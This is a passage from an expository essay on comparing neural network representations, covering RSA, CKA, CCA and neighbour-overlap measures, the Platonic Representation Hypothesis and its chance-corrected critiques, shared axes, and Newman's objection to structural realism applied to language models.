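Which transformations leave RSA unchanged depends on how dissimilarity is measured, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* points out. The neuroscientists who introduced RSA used the correlation between two inputs' responses across units, which a rotation can change. Suppose two units respond to input B with (1, 0) and to input C with (0, 3). From the first unit to the second, the response to B falls and the response to C rises, so the correlation is −1. After a quarter turn, the responses are (0, 1) and (−3, 0). Both now rise, so the correlation is +1. The distance between B and C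 is the same, but their correlation has gone from the lowest possible value to the highest. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) lists RSA among the rotation-invariant measures, which is correct for ordinary distances but not for these correlations.

Mutual nearest neighbours, or mKNN, requires less again. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define it as the average share of neighbours that the inputs have in common across the two networks:

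mKNN = average over inputs *i* of |*N*ˣ(*i*) ∩ *N*ʸ(*i*)| ÷ *k*

*N*ˣ(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs nearest to *i* in the first network, and the vertical bars give the number of inputs in both sets. With *k* = 1, the doubled copy scores 1. The copy multiplied by four scores two thirds, because only A's nearest neighbour has changed. Any distortion that preserves the neighbour sets leaves the score unchanged, including curved distortions that no matrix can describe.

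One can also tighten the requirement by degrees. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, give each shared neighbour a weight that shrinks as the two networks disagree about its distance:

weight = exp(−|log *d*ˣ − log *d*ʸ| ÷ *τ*)

The measure first rescales the distances in each network so that overall size does not count. The number *τ* sets the tolerance for differences in distance. If a distance is 10 per cent longer in one network than in the other, the weight is 0.91 when *τ* is 1, 0.39 when *τ* is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when *τ* is 0.01. With a very large *τ*, the measure becomes ordinary mKNN.

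You et al. introduced these weights because they thought earlier comparisons had mixed up two questions. mKNN differs from CKA both in looking only at nearby inputs and in ignoring the size of the distances. To separate the two, they built a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but still ignores the size of the distances. It compares the networks' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the points. In the triangle, the tree consists of the links A–B and A–C in all three copies, so the trees agree perfectly even in the copy multiplied by four, where the nearest neighbours do not.

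If RSA uses ordinary distances, all the measures except the spanning tree can be ranked from strictest to loosest, so a perfect score on one guarantees a perfect score on the next. If two networks match unit for unit, their Procrustes distance is zero, and if that distance is zero, their CKA is 1. If CKA is 1, all distances have the same order in both networks, so RSA is also 1 and the nearest neighbours match. None of these implications holds in reverse. The ranking applies only to perfect scores, because there is no common scale on which to compare a CKA of 0.97 with an RSA of 0.5.

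### Canonical correlation and empty agreement

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, does not fit into this sequence. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In symbols, the *i*th canonical correlation is

*ρ*ᵢ = largest possible correlation between *Xw*ᵢ and *Yv*ᵢ

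where *w*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the two lists of weights. The usual score is the average of the *ρ*ᵢ. If one multiplies a unit's responses by four, dividing its weight by four cancels the change. The same reasoning covers every linear map that one can undo, so CCA ignores stretching and shearing as well as rotation.

All three copies of the triangle therefore score 1. So does a network in which B and C are swapped, with B at (0, 3) and C at (1, 0), because the linear map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*y*/3, 3*x*) turns the first triangle into this one. After centring, a linear map connects any two triangles whose corners do not lie on a line. Any two such triangles must score 1, so the score carries no information about the two networks.

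Kornblith and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, every measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same score to all representations whose rows are linearly independent. In the square case, for example, if *X* has an inverse, then multiplying *X* by *X*⁻¹*Y* gives *Y*, so a suitable linear map always exists. Centring removes one dimension, so two units are enough for three inputs. Comparing layers of 2,048 units by CCA requires considerably more than 2,048 inputs, and some networks have layers with more units than training examples.

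A common remedy, SVCCA, discards the directions in which the inputs vary least before applying CCA. It usually keeps enough directions to account for 99 per cent of the variation. Unlike CCA, it is not invariant to every linear map, because stretching an axis can change which directions it discards.

For a related reason, Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one representation from another. Reversible transformations don't change it, so in a network whose steps are all reversible, every pair of layers has the same mutual information, however differently the layers arrange the inputs. Newman's objection to structural realism is that its claims are empty in the same way.

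The table gives the scores for the three copies of the triangle, with RSA based on ordinary distances.

| Measure | Perfect score | Quarter turn | First axis × 2 | First axis × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching distance | 0 | 3.65 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 2.23 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| RSA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| mKNN, *k* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
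| Average canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Testing whether the axes differ

Suppose that two networks have a CKA close to 1. It is tempting to conclude that they have converged on the same geometry while their axes remain arbitrary. The score supports the first half of this conclusion but not the second. If *s* is a rotation-invariant measure, then for every rotation *Q*

*s*(*XQ*, *Y*) = *s*(*X*, *Y*)

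The two networks would have received the same score whether their axes matched perfectly or not at all, so the score cannot show that axes fail to converge. To show that *only* the geometry converges, one needs a second test whose result can change under rotation.

Khosla and Williams illustrate the problem with AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of the 64 filters in its first layer detect edges at particular angles. When they applied a random rotation to the filters, the edge detectors largely disappeared, yet the original and rotated layers are equivalent under CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance.

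On the arbitrary basis hypothesis, separately trained networks converge on similar spaces but their axes point in unrelated directions. On the convergent basis hypothesis, individual units also come to respond in similar ways. To decide between them, researchers match the units of two networks and measure how well the matched units correlate. They then gradually rotate one network's space, from no rotation to a completely random one, and repeat the matching at each step. Rotation doesn't change the distances between points in the space. If the axes are arbitrary, the match should be no worse after rotation than before.

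One-to-one matching is impossible if the networks have different numbers of units, so Khosla and Williams use soft matching, which allows a unit to divide its match among several others. They compare this to shipping goods from one set of warehouses to another at the lowest total cost. A simpler method is to match each unit with its best partner and allow partners to be reused, but this favours wide networks. In their example, two three-unit networks have nothing in common, and a third network has six units that copy the units of both. By the simpler method, each small network matches the large one perfectly. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 50 per cent with the large one, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

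de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to 12 language models. They used the simpler kind of matching, but the rotated network has as many units as the original, so width cannot explain a difference between the two. They also chose the partners on one set of inputs and measured the correlations on another, which prevents lucky matches from raising the score. Finally, they searched for the rotation that gave the best match of all. If the axes were fully shared, this rotation would do no better than the original axes.

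The models' own axes matched better than random ones but worse than the best rotation, so the researchers call them "partially canonical". Khosla and Williams had also found an advantage for the original axes in image classifiers. These results, which CKA could not have revealed, count against the claim that only the geometry converges.

An axis that different networks share may not have a meaning people can interpret. De Varda and colleagues separate the claim that an axis recurs in different networks from the claim that it corresponds to something like sentiment or grammatical number. Researchers can test the first claim without knowing what any unit responds to. A unit that responds to several unrelated things might still have a close counterpart in another network.

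The way many networks compute also suggests that axes sometimes matter. These networks apply a function called ReLU to each unit's output, replacing negative numbers with zero. The original triangle has no negative coordinates, so ReLU doesn't change it. After the quarter turn, C is at (−3, 0), and ReLU moves it to (0, 0), where A already is. A and C are now the same point, even though the turn itself preserved all the distances.

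*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that a network's design makes special in this way. Word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, have no privileged basis, because they can be rotated without changing the result if the rest of the model is adjusted to match. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but does not guarantee it. Other causes may also contribute. De Varda and colleagues mention that a common training method adjusts each coordinate separately, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) traces shared axes to the constraints of the task.

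### Choosing what counts as structure

We can test by experiment whether two networks share their axes, but we can't use a similarity score to determine whether axes are part of the structure that matters. In the previous section, we called two structures the same if we could pair their objects so that the chosen relations matched. This means we have to choose the relations before we compare the structures. The triangle and its doubled copy have the same structure if the relation is "is the nearest neighbour of", but not if the relations are distances. Both answers are true, and studying the triangles further would not make either one the correct account of their structure.

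Researchers give reasons for choosing which transformations to ignore. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring every invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo such a map if its weights change to match, which leaves the network's output the same. Kornblith and colleagues replied that this overlooks how networks learn. If the starting weights favour no direction, rotating the representations doesn't change the likely course of training, but stretching them does. They also pointed out that distances are similar across separately trained networks and are useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one image to another. They therefore recommended ignoring only rotations and overall scale. Khosla and Williams object that even this ignores too much, since functions such as ReLU operate on individual axes.

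All three arguments rest on facts about networks rather than taste, but on different facts: what the next layer could compute with other weights, what training tends to produce, and what happens to each unit's output. Someone still has to decide which of these determines whether two representations are the same. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they call measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem", because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture.

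They also tested the measures by training ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starts and checking whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in the other networks. CKA identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time and the average canonical correlation 1.4 per cent of the time, though the gap was much smaller for another type of network. This is good evidence that CKA detects something that CCA misses. However, the test relies on the assumption that corresponding layers ought to be the most similar, which is itself a modest claim about convergence. Researchers who kept only the measures that confirmed such expectations would repeat the mistake of structural realists who call something structural because it survived.

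The right choice of measure also depends on the part of the network. At the output of a classifier, each column stands for a particular answer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* observes that a measure that ignored the order of the columns would treat two networks as equivalent even if they were completely certain of different answers. The same survey mentions word embeddings whose axes run between opposites such as "dark" and "bright", where a rotation would destroy the meaning of the axes. In networks that process images, many of the layers preserve the layout of the picture. Standard measures flatten this layout into a list, so scrambling the positions in the same way for every image doesn't change the score. Williams and colleagues therefore designed a measure that ignores shifts of the whole picture but not scrambling.

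One way to choose is to ask what the rest of the network does with a representation. If a later layer picks out the most similar of several stored examples, the neighbours may be all that matters. If it applies ReLU to each unit, the axes matter too. A readout that computes a weighted sum can work equally well after any invertible linear map, but only if someone adjusts its weights to match. This approach resembles Chakravartty's advice to believe in the properties through which things affect our instruments, with later layers in place of the instruments. On this approach, two networks can have the same structure for one purpose and different structures for another.

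## What has been found to converge between networks

How much two networks share depends on the measure and on which networks are compared. The closest matches come from networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Lu and colleagues trained two image classifiers on two collections of small photographs, with ten copies for each combination. For each group of ten, they looked for a single set of representations that could be rotated and reflected to match each network's own. In the simpler classifier, this shared set accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the last layer on one collection and 89 per cent on the other. It accounted for less in the early layers and in the deeper classifier. Lu and colleagues suggested that networks with more capacity have more freedom to settle on different representations.

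### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Six years later, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued nearly the opposite, that networks become more alike as they grow larger and more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. According to the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like shadows of one world, and networks trained on either are approaching the same statistical model of that world. One of the paper's theoretical reasons for expecting this is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few.

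Their first experiment compared 78 vision models, which differed in design, training data and training task. They grouped the models by how many tasks each could solve in a standard benchmark, and measured how often the models in a group agreed about which photographs were nearest neighbours. The most capable models resembled one another closely, while the weak ones varied.

A vision model and a language model cannot process the same input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, using the mutual nearest neighbour score (neighbour overlap for short). They calculated this score for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest.

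The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger vision models also agreed better with language models. CLIP had the highest scores, as one would expect of a vision model trained on pictures together with their captions. Its scores fell after further training on image classification alone.

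However, the highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues also described their models as measuring distance in increasingly similar ways, but neighbour overlap ignores the size of distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that they found only a "very weak trend" when they tried CKA, which depends on distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make this criticism exact by ranking standards of agreement from strict to loose. The hypothesis is that models agree by the strictest standard, under which all distances match, but the evidence for it meets one of the loosest.

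### Correcting for chance

A rising score is evidence of convergence only if unrelated networks of the same sizes would not produce the same rise. Gröger and colleagues showed that unrelated networks would produce it on many measures.

One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose we fill two tables with unrelated random numbers, each with *n* rows for the inputs and *d* columns for the units. In a space with many dimensions, random points all lie at about the same distance from one another. Both tables therefore have nearly the same pattern of distances, although neither contains any information about the other. The CKA between them is roughly

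chance CKA ≈ *d* ÷ (*d* + *n*)

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level for CKA is 0.2 for 256 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers these figures, but the chance level still grows with width. Larger models usually have wider layers, so their CKA scores would rise even if they had nothing more in common.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. Each network picks *k* neighbours for an input from the *n* − 1 other inputs. If the two lists are unrelated, each item on one list has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being on the other, so the expected overlap is

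chance overlap = *k* ÷ (*n* − 1)

For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or just under 1 per cent. The number of units doesn't appear in the formula.

The other cause of inflated scores is depth. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144, so keeping only the highest score favours deep networks on any measure.

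Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture has a random caption, and find the highest score again. The shuffle has to be the same in every layer.
3. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times to see what scores arise by chance.
4. Set a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the chance scores exceed.

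The calibrated score is then

(observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. If the observed CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.20. A neighbour overlap of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.02 hardly changes, falling to 0.13.

They applied the test to 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability before and after calibration. Procrustes distance takes longer to compute, so its figures come from 48 pairs.

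| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs they place near each other, but not on a single overall geometry. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle, Plato's student, discussed relations in his *Categories*. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with models trained on video.

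All 204 pairs of models scored above chance even on the global measures, but the tendency of those scores to rise with capability largely disappeared.

Shi and colleagues dispute even the loss of the trend. They suspect the step that takes the highest score over all layers, because the layers that score highest after shuffling may not be the ones that matched best before it. A few layers with a high chance level can raise the threshold for the whole network and hide a real rise in other layers. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of single models, without comparing any two models, which is good evidence that the correction causes it. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept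 its direction. The calibrated results therefore leave global convergence an open question.

### Neighbours without distances

You et al. raised a different objection. The trend might have survived for neighbour overlap because that measure is local, or because it ignores the size of distances. To find out which, they applied their spanning-tree measure, which is global but also ignores the size of distances, to the same 204 pairs with the same calibration.

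Agreement on spanning trees also rose with model size, and all 204 pairs scored above chance. Pairs that agreed more on neighbours also agreed more on trees, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. concluded that neighbour structure converges globally as well as locally, and that metric geometry converges much more weakly.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the two measures overlap. A minimum spanning tree must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree left that link out, swapping it in for a longer link from the same input would give a shorter tree that still connected everything. Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88 per cent of the links that the trees of a vision model and a language model share. The trees share more of the other links than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that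 the number of these grows with model size. The evidence for global convergence therefore mostly repeats the evidence for local convergence.

The evidence about metric geometry comes from the weighted scores, in which a smaller tolerance *τ* requires closer agreement about the length of each shared link. The weighted score for neighbours was 86 per cent of the unweighted score at *τ* = 1, 39 per cent at *τ* = 0.1 and 6 per cent at *τ* = 0.01. For spanning trees the figures were 83, 35 and 5 per cent.

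You and colleagues acknowledge that some fall is built into the measure. Unless two distances are exactly equal, a smaller *τ* always gives a smaller weight. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that the distances for shared neighbours differ by about 16 per cent on average, or 0.15 on the logarithmic scale that the measure uses, and that the mismatches follow an exponential distribution, in which small ones are more common than large ones. The average weight is then

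*τ* ÷ (*τ* + 0.15)

which gives 87, 40 and 6 per cent for the three tolerances, almost exactly the figures for neighbours. The drop to 6 per cent therefore does not require the two geometries to be wildly different. It is what a moderate, steady disagreement about distance looks like under a strict test.

The weakening of the trend with model size is not built in, since multiplying every score by the same small number would leave their order unchanged. You and colleagues measured the rank correlation between size and agreement within each family of models:

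| Models that vary in size | Links compared | No distance requirement | *τ* = 1 | *τ* = 0.1 | *τ* = 0.01 | *τ* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language | Spanning tree | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision | Neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision | Spanning tree | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

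The decline from *τ* = 1 to *τ* = 0.0001 is statistically significant in all four rows. But language and vision models differ at the settings in between. As language models grow, the match between their neighbours and those of vision models improves much more reliably than the match between distances. As vision models grow, the trend mostly persists even at *τ* = 0.01 and disappears only at the strictest settings, which reward links whose lengths match to within a tiny fraction of a per cent. Few links match that closely, so chance affects the score more, which alone would weaken a correlation. The results support the conclusion that neighbour structure converges more robustly than metric geometry, but they don't show that metric geometry fails to converge at all.

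### How fine the agreement is

In a set of 1,024 pictures, an input's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A picture of a rare car might have a lorry as its closest match because the set contains no similar car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between models survives when closer neighbours are available, by keeping *k* at 10 and enlarging the set. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but the two models almost never have the same neighbours. With enough pictures, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same model of car.

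When *k* grew in proportion to the set, at 1 per cent of the total, the overlap stayed about the same. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1 per cent. So the "local" agreement of the Aristotelian hypothesis is about fairly broad groups of similar things and doesn't extend to the closest matches.

Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. When the set grows and *k* stays fixed, the models are compared over shorter distances, where a small disagreement can change the list of neighbours. They are right, but scale doesn't explain why agreement stayed much stronger between two vision models or two language models when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set in the same way. Two vision models share fine structure that a vision model doesn't share with a language model.

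Agreement between vision and language models may be limited by missing information in captions, which rarely mention details such as the pose of a car. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to several hundred words for pictures of everyday objects and animals. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, it was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, which gives most weight to the main directions of variation. Measured by RSA, which compares the order of all distances, it was only 51 to 58 per cent. When they kept only the three main directions in each model, the RSA score between vision and language was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they restored the other directions.

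They conclude that the two kinds of model share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this less well: agreement was higher when they compared only pictures within the same category, reaching 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models, than when they compared the whole set. Some of the disagreement must therefore be in how the models arrange pictures from different categories, not only in fine detail.

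Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend had not continued after 2024. On the original pictures and captions, recent language models scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but agreed with vision models no better than the old trend predicted for much weaker models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace much of this shortfall to the captions. They compared 21 language models with one recent vision model, and correlated neighbour overlap with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the short and often uninformative Wikipedia captions, and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. The correlation apparently depended on how well the captions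 described the pictures rather than on how long they were.

The size of the overlap also depends on the captions. On the Wikipedia set, the best pair of layers from a vision model and a language model scored 0.143, while two vision models reached 0.538. On two sets with better captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. That was higher than the score for CLIP's picture and text representations, which were trained to match, but lower than the score for a newer model of the same kind.

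Herbst and colleagues also reduced each representation to its main directions of variation and found that about 100 dimensions accounted for most of the agreement between language and vision models. The language models' representations have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, so a language model shares only a small part of what it represents with a vision model.

### Single units, features and linear maps

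These measures all ignore rotation, so they cannot show whether networks share more than their geometry. Studies of individual units suggest that the orientation of a network's axes is not entirely arbitrary, although Maiorca treats it as an accident of the network's design and random initialization.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues began matching units across separately trained networks. One hypothesis from that period was that the units of different networks span similar spaces, even where individual units don't match. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues reported "Rosetta Neurons", single units that respond to the same visual patterns in vision models with different designs, tasks and training data. These show that some units recur, but not that units recur in general. Searching thousands of units for the best matches will also turn up some good matches by chance,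 as searching through layers does. De Varda and colleagues used rotation tests to guard against such chance matches and still found partly shared axes in language models. Networks of the same kind therefore partly share their axes as well as their geometry.

A feature can be spread across several units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Matching dictionaries from two language models would be evidence that the models share features as well as distances between representations. But two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different dictionaries because they start from different random weights, so a mismatch between two models may come from the autoencoders. A match is more informative, provided it is closer than the match between shuffled dictionaries and tests confirm that the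 models use the features.

Researchers can also test directly whether one network can use another's representations. In model stitching, they join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer, which they train, and measure how well the combination performs. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched together networks trained on different collections of photographs with little loss of performance. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Lu and colleagues found that early layers matched less well than late ones, but their comparison allowed only rotations and reflections, while a connecting layer can also stretch and shear. A language model joined to a vision model by a single linear layer could describe pictures and answer questions about them. Successful stitching shows that one network's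 representations contain information in a form the other can use, but it doesn't show whether the two networks arrange that information alike.

Mathematicians call a representation identifiable if the network's outputs determine it, perhaps up to some set of transformations. For a common kind of classifier, they determine it up to a linear map. Suppose the readout gives each possible answer *i* a list of weights *u*ᵢ, takes the dot product with the representation *h*, and turns the results into probabilities in the usual way. Leaving out constant terms, the probabilities satisfy

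log(*p*ᵢ ÷ *p*₀) = (*u*ᵢ − *u*₀) · *h*

where *p*₀ and *u*₀ belong to some reference answer. Now suppose a second network, with representation *g* and weights *v*ᵢ, gives the same probabilities for every input. Then

(*u*ᵢ − *u*₀) · *h* = (*v*ᵢ − *v*₀) · *g*

for every answer. If the representations have *D* dimensions, we can take *D* of these equations and collect the weight differences as the rows of two matrices, *U* and *V*. This gives *Uh* = *Vg*, and if both matrices have inverses,

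*h* = *U*⁻¹*Vg*

The matrices do not depend on the input, so the same linear map turns *g* into *h* every time.

This theorem proves that networks can share structure without sharing coordinates, but neighbour overlap measures a different kind of structure. A linear map keeps parallel arrows parallel, so if the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen" in one network, the two steps are also equal in the other. But the map can stretch the space and change which inputs are nearest neighbours. The theorem also assumes identical outputs. Two copies of a classifier nearly meet this condition, but a vision model and a language model have different sets of possible outputs.

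Shi and colleagues proved more about two simple models. The first, a linear autoencoder, compresses its input and then reconstructs it, using only linear steps. The last step can undo any invertible linear map applied to the compressed representation. The training procedure determines which map the network ends up with, and so whether distances match from one run to the next. The second model learns to tell related pairs of inputs from unrelated ones. Given enough data, two learners trained on different versions of this objective will have distances in the same order but of different sizes. This would explain why neighbours match better than distances across real networks. However, several of the predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on trained networks that do not meet the theorems' assumptions.

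### The level of structure a realist could claim

A structural realist looks for what survives a large change, as Fresnel's equations survived the loss of the ether. Two copies of one classifier differ much less than Fresnel's theory and Maxwell's do. The copies agree on most of the metric geometry of the last layer and on some of the axes, but this agreement could come from choices their designers made for both. Vision and language models provide a harder test because they share neither inputs nor training tasks.

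At that distance, the best-supported common structure is coarse neighbour structure, meaning which things belong broadly with which. This agreement remains after correction for chance, appears with video as well as pictures, and still tends to grow with the language model's capability when the captions are good. A realist could also say that the models agree roughly on distances, but the evidence doesn't establish that this agreement grows with capability too. The models typically share only one to four neighbours in ten, whereas Fresnel's equations passed into Maxwell's theory intact. The realist would therefore have to appeal to approximate continuity, as Worrall did for theories whose equations did not survive intact.

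The evidence does not establish that *only* structure converges. Rotation-invariant measures cannot show this, and studies of individual units count against it for networks of the same kind. For vision and language models, the published comparisons of geometry do not settle the question.

Structural realists also restrict their claim to operative structure, the part of a theory that produces its success. Herbst and colleagues found that agreement with a vision model correlated with a language model's scores on general knowledge and school science, but not significantly with its scores on mathematical word problems. The shared structure may therefore matter for some abilities and not others, but a correlation cannot establish that it produces those abilities. Testing that would require disturbing the hundred or so shared dimensions, leaving the rest of the representation alone, and checking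 whether the model's knowledge scores fell more than its mathematics scores.

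## Newman's objection and whether shared structure says anything

Bertrand Russell concluded in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the physical world. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing, because we can learn only how many things there are from a purely structural claim about them. The same objection threatens the claim that a neural network has learned the structure of the world.

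### Any three things form any triangle

Suppose we hear that three objects have the structure of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, but not what the objects are or what counts as distance among them. A teapot, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower will do. We pair each object with a corner of the triangle, in any order, and define the "D-distance" between two objects as the distance between their corners:

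- D(teapot, Moon) = 3
- D(Moon, Eiffel Tower) = 4
- D(teapot, Eiffel Tower) = 5

The objects now have exactly the structure in the description. D-distance has nothing to do with how far apart they are in space, but the description did not mention space. The same steps work for any three objects and any triangle, so we learned from the description only that there are three objects.

D-distance counts as a relation even though we made it up, because logicians treat a relation as a set of ordered pairs. In an example from Frigg and Votsis, the relation of being someone's father is the set of all pairs in which the first member is the father of the second. Set theory guarantees that every such set exists, whether or not anyone has a use for it. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting the pairs of an object with itself, and each pair is either in a given set or not. So there are 2⁹, or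 512, two-place relations among a teapot, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower, and they include every pattern that a two-place relation can form on three objects.

The general proof is just as short. Take a structure with a relation *R* and any collection with at least as many members. Let *e* assign a different member of the collection to each object in the structure, and define a new relation *R*\* as follows:

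*R*\*(*e*(*x*), *e*(*y*)) holds exactly when *R*(*x*, *y*) holds

The chosen members of the collection then have the required structure by definition. "Any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure", Newman wrote, as long as there are enough of them. The blog post *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* quotes this passage and concludes that if a scientific model represents the world whenever some relations in the world share its structure, it represents any world with enough things in it. As the philosopher Roy Cook put it, this would reduce physics to counting.

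Newman anticipated the reply that made-up relations do not count. In a passage that appears in *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, he wrote that defenders of this reply would have to stop distinguishing real relations from fictitious ones and instead distinguish "important" relations from "trivial" ones, which he thought much harder to defend. Commentators usually think Russell accepted the objection in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928. Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the text of the letter is missing a crucial "not", which has misled readers about how Russell saw the challenge.

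### What is left of a Ramsey sentence

Russell thought we know only the structure of things, even of tables and rabbits. Later structural realists accept that we have ordinary knowledge of observable things, and use a Ramsey sentence to replace only the terms for unobservable ones. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that Newman's objection applies to their view too.

Smithson (2017) gives a small example in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*. A Ramsey sentence states that something has a certain observable property and that there are three unobservable things *x*, *y* and *z*. It also states that one relation holds from *x* to *z* and from *y* to *z*, and that another holds from *z* to *x*. Given any three unobservable things, we can let the first relation be the set {(*x*, *z*), (*y*, *z*)} and the second be {(*z*, *x*)}. So the sentence is false only if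 nothing has the observable property or there are fewer than three unobservable things.

The same holds for any consistent theory. Its Ramsey sentence is true if everything the theory implies about observable things is true and there are enough unobservable things. Jeffrey Ketland worked out the argument in detail in 2004. Demopoulos and Friedman wrote that "only cardinality questions are open to discovery!" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An antirealist such as van Fraassen already accepts what a good theory implies about observable things, so a structural realist who believes only the Ramsey sentence disagrees with him only about how many unobservable things there are.

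This undermines the soap film example, where the reversal of the reflected light seemed to explain why the film looks black, whatever the light wave is made of. If we claim only that *some* quantity reverses at the front surface, we can invent one that does so by definition, and the invented quantity doesn't explain why the film looks black.

Worrall and Zahar concede that a Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content, but argue that empirical content, as they understand it, is enough for a form of realism. Pierre Cruse, and Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, defend the view by pointing out that some words, such as "extended", apply to both observable and unobservable things. If we leave these words in the sentence, an arbitrary set of pairs may no longer satisfy it. Demopoulos replied that the sentence still expresses no more than the theory's observational content and a claim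 about how many things there are. Versions of the objection also arise when we describe structure with mathematical models instead of sentences.

### A network's geometry and the world's

Suppose that a language model has a representation for each of a thousand cities, and someone claims that the geometry of these representations mirrors the structure of the world. If this means only that the cities stand in *some* relation with the same structure, Newman's construction makes the claim true. We can define two cities as "network-close" to the extent that the model's representations of them are close. Under this relation, the cities have exactly the same geometry as the representations. The same construction would work if the model were untrained, with random weights, or if we replaced the cities with any other thousand objects.

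The claim becomes substantial if we name the relation in advance. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) describes a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from language models' representations. They found directions along which the representations of events lay roughly in chronological order. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour words with a standard set of coordinates for how colours look, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Both tests could have failed, provided that the researchers tried each probe on items it had not been trained on, because a flexible enough probe can fit any coordinates it is trained on.

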